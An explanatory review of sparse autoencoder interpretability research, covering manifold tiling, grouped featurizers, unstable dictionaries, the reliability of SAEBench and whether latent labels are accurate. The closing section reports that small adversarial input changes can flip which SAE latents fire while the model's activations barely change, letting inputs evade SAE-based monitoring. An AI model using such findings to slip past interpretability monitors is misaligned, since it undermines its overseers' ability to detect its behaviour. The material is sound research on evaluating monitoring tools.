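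Their subspace recovery theorem gives three conditions for capturing a manifold. The dictionary must contain k latents that span exactly the manifold's subspace, the SAE must reconstruct the manifold with an error of at most λ, and the absolute cosine between any two latents in the dictionary must be below 1/(2k − 1). If these conditions hold, an idealised procedure that picks latents one at a time will capture the manifold with an error proportional to λ.

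These conditions are hard to meet. For a circle, k is 2 and the limit on the cosine is 1/3. Both month dictionaries exceed that limit because their directions have an absolute cosine of 0.5 with each other. Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents with cosines of at least 0.5 in a published SAE for Mistral 7B, so that dictionary fails the condition for every manifold that needs two or more dimensions. The idealised procedure also allows negative strengths, unlike an ordinary SAE. The theorem assumes that the right latents are already in the dictionary, so it doesn't predict that training will find them.

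Dalili and Mahdavi give two reasons to expect tiling instead. If only one latent may fire for each month, every point on the circle must lie close to some latent's direction. Keeping the error within 10% of the radius then takes 32 latents, and halving the error roughly doubles the number. For a feature that fills d dimensions but can use only k < d latents at once, they prove that the number of latents grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d−k)/k) as the permitted error ε shrinks. In artificial data, halving the number of active latents (L0) in a TopK SAE from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that accounted for most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 647, while the number for a 4-dimensional feature stayed near 8.

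Their other reason is the L1 penalty. They prove that even when an SAE's perpendicular latents already span the feature's subspace, adding a direction between them lowers the loss, as the diagonal direction did in the two-neuron example. The proof assumes the best possible codes and does not cover TopK SAEs.

### What SAEs do with known manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues first tested their account on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices, in a space of 128 dimensions. Each data point was the sum of positions on four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. When k was too low, unrelated manifolds shared the same latents. When k was high, many redundant latents fired at each point. The best k depended on the measure, even though the number of concepts was known. Capture scores peaked near k = 4, while the latents sorted most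 cleanly into one group per manifold at k of about 8 to 16.

They then trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold's variance they explained together. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. The SAEs showed dilution, preserving the shapes but spreading them over many partly redundant latents.

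Some of these pieces are meaningful on their own. On the helix of years, most SAEs had latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 is easy to label, and a model that processes numbers digit by digit might use such a unit. So finding a curve does not by itself show that the whole curve is the right unit of description.

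### Finding the groups afterwards

If a concept is spread over many latents, researchers could try to reassemble it from a trained SAE. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because two latents that jointly span a plane may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of firing instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when latent i is active and −1 when it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

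p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single latents. The term hᵢ accounts for how often a latent fires overall, and Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly two latents depend on each other once the model has accounted for the other latents. Latents that capture a manifold fire together, so their couplings J are positive. In shattering, one latent's firing makes the others less likely to fire, so the couplings are negative. Dilution produces both positive and negative couplings. An algorithm then groups latents that have strong couplings of either sign.

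On a Llama SAE with 32,768 latents, this procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a group nobody was looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text. But Bhalla and colleagues compared the Ising couplings with other similarity measures on only three latents from each of three known manifolds. A simpler measure, the conditional probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the manifolds about as well. They call this kind of grouping "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

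Grouping methods can also do worse when concepts tend to occur together. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) tested two methods on an SAE trained on artificial data. When the concepts occurred independently, the groups explained on average 60% of the variance of the true features with one method and 65% with the other. When some concepts tended to occur together, these averages fell to 41% and 59%.

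### Unstable dictionaries and brittle steering

Bhalla and colleagues argue that manifolds explain why dictionaries differ between runs. Many tilings of a curve are equally good, so which one training produces depends on chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fill similar subspaces from run to run, which fits this explanation.

They offer a similar explanation for why steering with a single latent often works poorly. In the first month dictionary, adding the May latent at strength 1 to the activation for January produces exactly March. At strength 3, the result still hasn't reached May's direction, and it lies more than two and a half times as far from the centre as any real month. The model may respond unpredictably to an activation that far out. Moving from January to May along the circle requires raising one latent while lowering another.

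Both explanations are plausible, but Bhalla and colleagues tested neither directly. They did not check whether the latents that fail to recur are the ones on manifolds, or whether steering along a curve works better than steering with the best single latent.

Instability can also arise without manifolds, since spare latents alone were enough to produce it in Song and colleagues' artificial data. Manifolds also do not readily explain the unstable word-fragment latents in GPT-2, because the fragments do not form an obvious curve, though they might share a subspace for other reasons.

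If the month example had four evenly spaced latents in each dictionary instead of three, every latent would have one in the other dictionary within 45 degrees, so their cosine would be at least 0.71, just above the threshold. With twelve, the nearest would be within 15 degrees and the cosine at least 0.97. Two runs should therefore match well on a circle if SAEs spread it over many evenly spaced latents. A rotated tiling can produce many orphans only if the latents are few or uneven, or if the subspace has more dimensions, where the nearest latents can be farther apart. Weekdays and months are thus unlikely to explain much of the disagreement between seeds.

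### Learning groups from the start

A more direct remedy is to make the group the basic unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers. These divide the code into groups of b numbers, typically two to four, and their standard version keeps the k groups with the greatest length:

x̂ = Σ D_g z_g, summed over the k groups g with the largest ‖z_g‖

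Here z_g is the code of one group and D_g contains its b directions. The length ‖z_g‖ indicates how strongly the concept is present, and the entries of z_g, which may be negative, give a position within the concept. For any rotation Q, the directions D_gQ with the code Qᵀz_g produce the same output and the same length. The axes inside a group are therefore arbitrary, and only its subspace matters. The two month dictionaries would become a single group with the same plane.

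In an artificial test with known manifolds, the group that best matched each concept reconstructed 93% to 97% of the concept's variance, while the best-matching latent of a TopK SAE reconstructed about 53%. Earlier researchers had found neurons in the vision model Inception v1 that each detect curves at certain angles, and Fel and colleagues found a single 16-dimensional group that responded to curves at every angle. In DINOv3, another vision model, groups used two to four dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. One group tracked the amount of light on rendered objects, whatever the object, as the researchers moved an artificial sun.

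Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity would not suit language well if applied directly, because language may have a different structure, such as hierarchies or changes over time. Dalili and Mahdavi have nevertheless tested a similar method, SASA, on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. On GPT-2, they compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs of 24,576 latents, so both had the same number of directions. The table shows SASA's results next to the best score among the three SAE designs.

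| Measure on GPT-2 | Best SAE | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a concept family, such as which weekday | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Language-model performance kept after reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Accuracy of labels at predicting activity | 88.4% | 83.2% |

In the first row, each method could use at most six directions per family. The absorption scores favour SASA somewhat by design, because they count a whole group of six directions as one unit but each SAE latent separately. The lower label score reflects a real drawback for an atlas, because one short description may not cover everything a group responds to.

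The groups also affected the model's output. After a prompt that called for a month, Mistral 7B gave month names a total probability of 86%. Removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace lowered this to 41%, while removing a random subspace left it unchanged. Adding a vector from the group to other prompts raised the probability of month names from 6% to 79%. These results do not show that the month group steers the model better than a well-chosen single latent would.

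### Would another run find the same groups?

Learning groups removes the ambiguity in the month example, because the axes inside a group don't matter. But it doesn't guarantee that training will put each concept in one group. Jerpelea and Ananthram trained ten block-sparse featurizers on the same artificial data, changing only the seed. The data had 128 features, half of them straight lines and half curved. Each featurizer had twice as many groups as there were features, and each group had enough dimensions for any one feature.

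Most features were consistent across runs. A single group almost always recovered each line, sphere, helix or torus, but other features, such as some of the circles and disks, occupied one group in some runs and two in others. Every feature fitted into one group in at least one run, so the splits came from training, not from the feature's shape. Changing the number of groups didn't prevent the splits, and every feature split when twice the correct number of groups were active. On data with correlated concepts, a modified selection rule that discourages overlapping groups from firing together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77% to 90%.

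These were favourable conditions, with a known number of active concepts and groups of a suitable size. When Jerpelea and Ananthram trained on the vision models DINOv3 and CLIP, most features were spread over several groups. The artificial data also showed the opposite problem, with one three-dimensional group sometimes absorbing up to three unrelated straight-line features. Mixing groups of different sizes failed because features settled into groups of the wrong size early in training and stayed there. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses annotated objects in images to help gather each concept into one group. That may make the groups more coherent, but it gives up part of the appeal of an SAE, which is that nobody has to choose the concepts beforehand.

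Comparing subspaces raises the same measurement problems as comparing latents. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on Boltz-1, a protein model, and compared the subspaces spanned by groups of latents on a scale from 0 to 1. For twenty latents that detect the amino acids, the overlap between runs was 0.85 when the researchers paired latents by direction, but 0.36 when they paired them by when the latents fire. Both are far above the roughly 0.05 expected by chance, but the group looks much more reproducible under the first method. As with the unstable latents in GPT-2, agreement also means less when the subspaces are large.

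Bhalla and colleagues found apparently stronger agreement between SAEs they trained on Llama. The decoder directions were poorly aligned, but the codes of different SAEs arranged inputs from one manifold in much the same way. Some of this similarity is expected because, as Bhalla and colleagues note, any SAE that reconstructs activations accurately has to preserve their geometry. The comparison also starts from a manifold that someone has already found, so it cannot show that two atlases would lead a reader to the same list of manifolds.

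There is little evidence on whether separate training runs find the same groups in language models. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA on GPT-2 with three seeds and got similar scores each time, but the groups could still have differed. One of their GPT-2 groups contains days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. If another run gave each of these a separate group, its atlas would have an entry for days of the week, while the first atlas would have only a broad entry for time.

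## Can standard benchmarks tell a good dictionary from a poor one?

If training can produce many different dictionaries, researchers can score them and keep the best. They usually do this with SAEBench, a suite of automated tests. *SAEBench* (2025), which introduced the suite, explains that earlier tests each covered one aspect of SAE performance, so many researchers had settled for the best reconstruction at a given sparsity. The suite adds tests of how well latents match human concepts and how precisely researchers can edit a model through those latents.

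Because the true features are unknown, all of these scores are indirect evidence. They help someone choose an atlas only if better dictionaries get better scores.

### What the tests measure

Explained variance compares the SAE's errors with those of a trivial guess, the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The reconstruction score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average. A common version of automated interpretation tests each label on 100 passages, half of which activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5.

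Sparse probing starts from a property people have already annotated, such as whether a text is in French. It picks the k latents whose activity differs most between texts with and without the property, and trains a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy at k = 1 means a single latent tracks the property well.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then removes the N latents that matter most to one probe and compares how much accuracy each probe loses. If removing the latents for "nurse" lowers that probe's accuracy by 20 percentage points and the accuracy of the other three by an average of 5 points, the score is 0.15.

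Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose every professor in the probe's training texts is a man and every nurse is a woman, so the probe can tell the professions apart by gender. The test removes the N latents most associated with gender and measures the probe's accuracy on balanced texts. If the biased probe scores 60% before the removal and 75% after it, and an unbiased probe scores 90%, the removal has closed half of the gap and the SCR score is 0.5.

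RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one fact without changing others. For example, researchers transfer some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. The score averages how often the target fact changes ("cause") and how often the other facts stay the same ("isolation").

### Scores that ignore the directions

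Chanin, one of SAEBench's developers, audited six of the suite's tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). One control shuffled the decoder directions among a Gemma Scope SAE's latents, so each latent still fired on the same text but contributed another latent's direction to the reconstruction. Another gave the SAE random weights and set its threshold so that about as many latents fired as in the original. The table includes sae-probes, a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

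| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled directions | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling didn't change the probing and label scores, because those tests use only the encoder. A dictionary is a set of decoder directions, so strictly speaking these tests don't evaluate the dictionary. Someone who used the shuffled SAE for steering would almost always add the wrong direction.

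In the last column, an SAE with random weights scores about 0.74 on probing and 0.69 on labels, so the practical baseline is well above 0.5. The trained SAE's 0.79 on labels is only about 0.10 higher than the random SAE's score.

### Artificial data with a known answer

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data for which the right dictionary was known. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of 3,200 features with random directions. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one latent was above 0.8.

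In the more realistic version of the data, some features were much more frequent than others. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent. A TopK SAE recovered 43%. When all features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

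The TopK result shows that the equal-frequency data contained enough information to identify the features, so the data cannot explain the other designs' poor results. But the test is harsh, with one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B typically had one active latent for every 14. If that ratio is any guide, features in a real model interfere with each other less than those in the test.

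A score can also rank dictionaries well even if its absolute value is a poor measure of quality. Korznikov and colleagues trained the same four designs at two sparsity settings on a larger artificial dataset with correlated and hierarchical features, taken from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Ranking the eight SAEs by explained variance gives the same order as ranking them by feature recovery, except for one swapped pair of neighbours. The absolute values were still misleading, since one Matryoshka SAE explained 84% of the variance although the true features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.38 with their closest latents.

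Explained variance doesn't always rank dictionaries correctly either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matching Pursuit SAEs, which use a more elaborate encoder, exploit interference between features to improve their reconstruction without learning the features themselves. In their earlier experiment with too low an L0, an incorrect dictionary reconstructed the data better than the correct one.

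### Freezing part of the SAE at random

Real activations come with no answer key, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only in part. They used three such baselines:

- The Frozen Decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. The encoder trains as usual, so each latent can still learn which text to fire on and how strongly.
- The Soft-Frozen Decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stays at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains as usual.
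- The Frozen Encoder keeps the random encoder weights, which fix what each latent responds to. Training can still change the decoder directions and the threshold at which each latent fires.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each number is an average over three seeds.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | Editing (RAVEL) |
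|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability and editing figures come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, but the probing figure comes from the Frozen Decoder. No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on all three measures. For instance, the Frozen Decoder does poorly at editing, and only about 30% of the Frozen Encoder's latents got a label score above 0.7.

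The editing gap is also wider than it looks. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would never change the target fact but always preserve the others. Measured from 0.5, the Frozen Decoder's score of 0.554 is a gain of 0.054, only a quarter of the trained SAE's gain. On a layer of Llama 3 8B, one baseline failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at exactly chance, but still scored 0.485 for editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.527 there, so on that layer the test hardly separates a working SAE from a broken one.

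The Soft-Frozen Decoder is the most successful baseline and also the one with the most freedom. Every latent can learn to lean strongly towards a feature, and its encoder can learn to detect that feature without any restriction. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point r can be 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Its cosine with u is then 0.6, compared with typically about 0.02 for two random directions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in a space of 2,304 dimensions, there is practically no chance that a given feature lies within reach of any latent, but that is true only if reaching a feature means pointing straight at it.

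Results under a stricter limit partly address this objection. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with u. Explained variance fell to 0.691, but the probing score was still 0.637 and the editing score 0.681. The probing and editing scores therefore depend surprisingly little on the latents' directions.

Both decoder baselines do well on probing because the test uses only the encoder, which is trained normally in each. The Frozen Encoder does well because some of its 73,728 random detectors will match almost any concept to some degree by chance, and the test selects the best ones.

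The differences that remain are mostly real. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. Some of the other comparisons may also involve real differences that three seeds each were too few to detect.

### Randomising the model instead

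Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the originals. In one variant they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. Another variant used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, which removed any consistent link between the text and the activations.

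They trained TopK SAEs on each version and had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents per SAE. To score a label, the same model used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were the ones on which the latent fired. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. The gap was larger for the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that label scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

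A random transformer knows nothing about language, but its activations still depend on the text. Suppose that the token embeddings are sparse sums of features, x = Dz. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z, which is the same sparse code with new directions. An SAE can recover this code, and a label like "the word 'average'" may then predict a latent's activity perfectly. The label is accurate, but it describes the input and nothing that the model has learned. (Real layers also contain nonlinear functions. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, small random networks seemed to preserve sparse structure and sometimes to increase it.)

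Heap and colleagues did find one simple measure that separated trained models from random ones, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the latents in later layers fired on an increasingly varied set of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, latents fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. Gerasimov and colleagues found with GPT-2 that retraining the SAE also separates the two kinds of model.

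Méloux and colleagues propose using such controls as a formal significance test. Researchers compute the same score for B randomised networks and then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 0.05. A low p-value shows that the model's training affected the score, but not that the individual labels are right. Checking the labels requires testing the latents themselves.

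### An uninformative test is not a negative result

If an SAE with frozen directions gets nearly the same score as a trained one, the score can't show whether the trained SAE's directions are good or bad. These experiments therefore don't establish that SAEs learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". Heap and colleagues likewise don't claim that SAEs fail to capture what trained transformers have learned.

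TopK did much better than the other designs on the artificial data, but on Gemma the frozen versions of every design, including TopK, scored close to the trained one. These scores cannot detect learned directions, so they cannot show that TopK failed to learn them on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues infer that TopK's advantage was an artefact of the simplified data, but this doesn't follow, and the advantage may or may not carry over to Gemma.

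Comparisons between seeds give better evidence that ordinary training does learn directions. Korznikov and colleagues observed that many decoder directions in one SAE had moved little after 5% of training, by which point most of the improvement in reconstruction had already happened. They suggest that SAEs may mainly learn to select from a nearly random dictionary. But if two latents from separate runs both leaned towards the same feature as far as the Soft-Frozen limit allows, their cosine similarity would be only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Two of Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs for Gemma 2 2B had an average similarity of 0.79. Many latents in those SAEs must therefore have moved far from their random starting points towards common directions by the end of training, though those directions need not be the model's true features.

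### The audit of SAEBench

A score might still be good enough to compare two dictionaries, even if its absolute level means little. Chanin tested this in three ways. The simplest was to run each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed. If those scores have standard deviation s, the scores of two SAEs, each tested once, must differ by about 3.93s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

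Chanin also trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with k set to 50 or 100, and scored copies of each saved during training. An SAE's latents should generally get better as it trains, so a score that keeps falling is probably measuring something other than their quality.

The remaining check used 35 SAEs of five designs trained on SynthSAEBench, the artificial dataset with known features. For each test, Chanin calculated the rank correlation between an SAE's score and its true quality, measured as the average cosine similarity between its latents and their matching features. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs perfectly, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to quality. Chanin could not include automated interpretation, which requires real text, or RAVEL, which requires a real language model.

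| Test | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true quality | Score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.008 | not tested separately | rises |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 | rises |
| Automated interpretation | 0.016 | not testable | rises |
| RAVEL | 0.004 | not testable | rises |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.039 | −0.03 | rises slightly |
| TPP, N = 500 | 0.039 | 0.60 | falls |
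| SCR, N = 10 | 0.031 | 0.65 | falls for two of the four SAEs |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.086 | −0.64 | falls |

TPP and SCR do not reliably distinguish good SAEs from poor ones, and Chanin recommends that researchers stop using them for evaluation. At its standard setting of N = 10, TPP is unrelated to true quality, and its average score of 0.025 on the Gemma Scope SAE is smaller than the smallest reliable difference between scores. SCR appears to track true quality reasonably well at N = 10, but at N = 500 better SAEs tend to get lower scores. Even at N = 10, a perfect SAE, built from the true features and their true activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. SCR's correlation with true quality at N = 10 also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the features in the artificial data fired or how much their strengths varied.

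Yet TPP and SCR are two of the three tests that detected the shuffled directions. Unlike probing, they are sensitive to the decoder, but they don't reliably measure its quality.

Chanin found sae-probes the most reliable test and attributes this to its 113 datasets and careful classifier fitting. Ordinary sparse probing also tracked the true quality of SAEs fairly well on the artificial data, but it could not separate good SAEs from very good ones. At k = 16, almost every trained SAE identified single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average similarity between latents and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

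### When the candidates are similar

Someone choosing an atlas often has to compare dictionaries that differ in one setting. To test such a comparison, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished them. Four were basic statistics such as reconstruction error, and the other three were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and the main RAVEL score. For these three, the choice of variant explained only about a quarter of the variation, and the rest came from the training seed and fluctuations during training.

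On nine scores, including the standard versions of TPP and SCR, a different variant came first with each seed. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have found a winner on each score that depended on the seed. The scores also didn't agree with each other enough to make up for this noise. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44 for the four very different SAEs in the training experiment, but 0.08 for the four similar variants. Chanin used only three seeds and one language model, so the percentages are rough.

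More seeds and more datasets would reduce this noise, but two dictionaries with the same score can still contain different latents. Ghosh and colleagues ran SAEBench on the SAEs from their training-data experiment. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens did about as well at sparse probing as the reference SAEs trained on 500 million, and sometimes better. In many settings their labels also scored higher. Yet the BatchTopK dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens shared hardly any latents with the reference. Sparse probing tests only whether some latent tracks each of the chosen concepts, so two dictionaries can both do well on it even if nearly all their other latents differ.

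Benchmark scores are therefore most useful for rejecting dictionaries. An SAE is a poor candidate if it does no better than one with random weights or if its reconstruction is far worse than its rivals'. Among the rest, it makes sense to choose by the test closest to the intended use, provided that the difference exceeds the noise and that frozen baselines trained on the same data score clearly lower. A good sae-probes score is relevant for someone who wants to detect a topic in text but not for someone who wants to steer a model, because the score would be the same if every direction belonged to the wrong latent.

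An average like this is weak evidence about any particular entry. SAEBench labels 1,000 randomly chosen latents by default, so in a dictionary of 65,536, any given latent has about a 1.5% chance of being in the sample. The atlas would get nearly the same score whether its label for a "deception" latent was right or wrong.

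## Do individual features mean and do what their labels say?

Someone who looks up a latent labelled "harmful request" will probably assume that it fires only on harmful requests and on all of them. They may also expect that strengthening or removing it will change how the model handles such requests, and that doing the same to an unrelated latent would not. Any one of these four claims can be true without the others. The usual label scores mostly test whether the latent fires only on the concept.

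### Missed cases

Suppose that 10,000 passages include 100 harmful requests, and the latent fires on 21 of the passages:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 20 | 80 |
| Anything else | 1 | 9,899 |

When the latent fires, the passage is a harmful request 95% of the time (its precision), and the latent stays inactive on 99.99% of passages that aren't harmful requests (its specificity). But it fires on only 20% of harmful requests (its sensitivity). In a typical label test, the latent fires on half of the passages. The label would correctly predict activity on 95% of the active passages and 99% of the inactive ones, because harmful requests that the latent misses make up under 1% of inactive passages. The label would therefore score about 97%, even though a monitor relying on this latent would miss four out of five harmful requests.

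Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for such gaps without using labels, since a mismatch between a latent and its label may be due to a poor label. For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts on which it fires and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of these new texts on which it fired. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the tested latents had a label score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth.

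The new texts were good imitations. In a blind review of 62 texts that had failed to activate their latent, human annotators called 79% indistinguishable from the original excerpts, compared with 83% for genuine excerpts.

Most of the well-labelled latents in this test were therefore sensitive, but the test is lenient in two ways. First, Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened versions of their own excerpts, which removed 79% of the latents they had sampled. Second, the new texts imitate cases that the latent already detects. If a "harmful request" latent fires only on questions about explosives, the new texts will also be about explosives, and the latent will score well even though it misses questions about poisons.

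Features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive, meaning they were less likely to fire when they should. Sensitivity averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. Absorption is one likely reason for the decline.

### Latents, neurons and random directions

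The most favourable recent evidence about labels comes from *SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026), which used an SAE with 65,536 latents, trained on Llama 3.1 8B, to find concepts in clinical-trial protocols that help predict a trial's outcome. Language models named each latent and tested the name on new passages. Shen repeated the procedure with the 4,096 individual neurons of the layer the SAE was trained on and with 65,536 random directions.

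Shen also used a collection of 1,000 trials in which experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single latent, neuron or random direction on half of the trials and tested it on the other half. The table counts an attribute as detected if the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was above 0.5. (The "harmful request" latent above would fail, with an F1 of 0.33.)

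| Test | SAE latents | Neurons | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that pass, strongest passages only | 46% | 25% | 20% |
| Names that pass, weak passages included | 25% | 7% | 4% |
| Expert attributes detected, out of 167 | 58 | 5 | 19 |

The SAE latents were also far more specific. They were strongly active only 2% to 4% of the time on passages that a language model had written to fit some other latent's name, compared with 36% to 66% for neurons and random directions.

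The comparison of names favors the SAE. Shen named 11,082 latents and kept the 1,772 whose names passed a similar test, and the latents in the table come from that selection. The neurons and random directions were not screened. Even after screening, more than half of the latents failed when they were given new names and tested on new passages. The expert attributes are better evidence because the SAE and the random dictionary had the same number of directions to choose from. An SAE latent was three times as likely as a random direction to detect an attribute, although no single latent detected any of the other 109 attributes.

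Shen's tests show that SAE training finds directions that match human concepts much better than chance. They don't test whether Llama uses those directions.

### Second meanings and near-duplicates

A latent may also have a second meaning that its label leaves out. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, both very rare. A random set of test passages will probably contain neither, in which case the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score because it correctly predicts that the latent won't fire on any of them.

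Their alternative is to show a judge model the label and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and ask it to put them in order. Guessing gives the right order one time in six. They applied this test to more than 28,000 latents from over 600 SAEs and sorted the latents by dominance, which is a latent's average share of the total activity:

ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σ fⱼ(x)

If three latents fire on a token with strengths 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total activation are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The judge found the right order 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Zhang and Wang conclude that the latents that matter most to the model's computation are systematically less likely to have a single meaning.

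A gap of 2.3 percentage points is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. The gap was about six points for BatchTopK SAEs, but for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs the dominant latents did slightly better than the rest. A label can also name the right concept without explaining what makes the latent fire more strongly, so a wrong order doesn't necessarily indicate a second meaning. Dominance measures how large a latent is in the code, not how much it affects the model's output. The claim has more direct support from 210 SAEs trained on artificial data with known concepts, across which the dominant latents were less likely to confine their activity to one concept.

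In the median SAE, dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many close neighbours (a decoder cosine above 0.7) as the average active latent. Two such neighbours can have quite different labels. In an SAE for Pythia 160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in the sample but only 7 times together, yet their decoder directions have a cosine of 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to the activations for 18 prompts, both raised the model's score for the next word "aim" by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61), and their overall effects were very similar.

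The labels describe only when these two latents fire, though a reader of the atlas would expect from them that the latents do different things. Suvorikova and colleagues proved that when a latent fires can be unrelated to the direction it adds, and this pair is a partial example from a real model.

### Small changes to the input

A latent's firing can also depend on details unrelated to its label. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) searched for tiny input changes that alter which latents fire. In most of their scenarios, they could manipulate the SAE-based interpretation of the text without notably affecting the model's own activations. Thresholds are one possible cause. If a latent fires only above 1, a shift from 1.01 to 0.99 turns it off, although the activation has hardly changed.

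The researchers had to search for these changes, so ordinary rewording may have much less effect. The result matters most for monitoring, where a user may have a reason to evade detection. Li and colleagues conclude that SAE concepts may be unsuitable for oversight without further processing to remove this noise.

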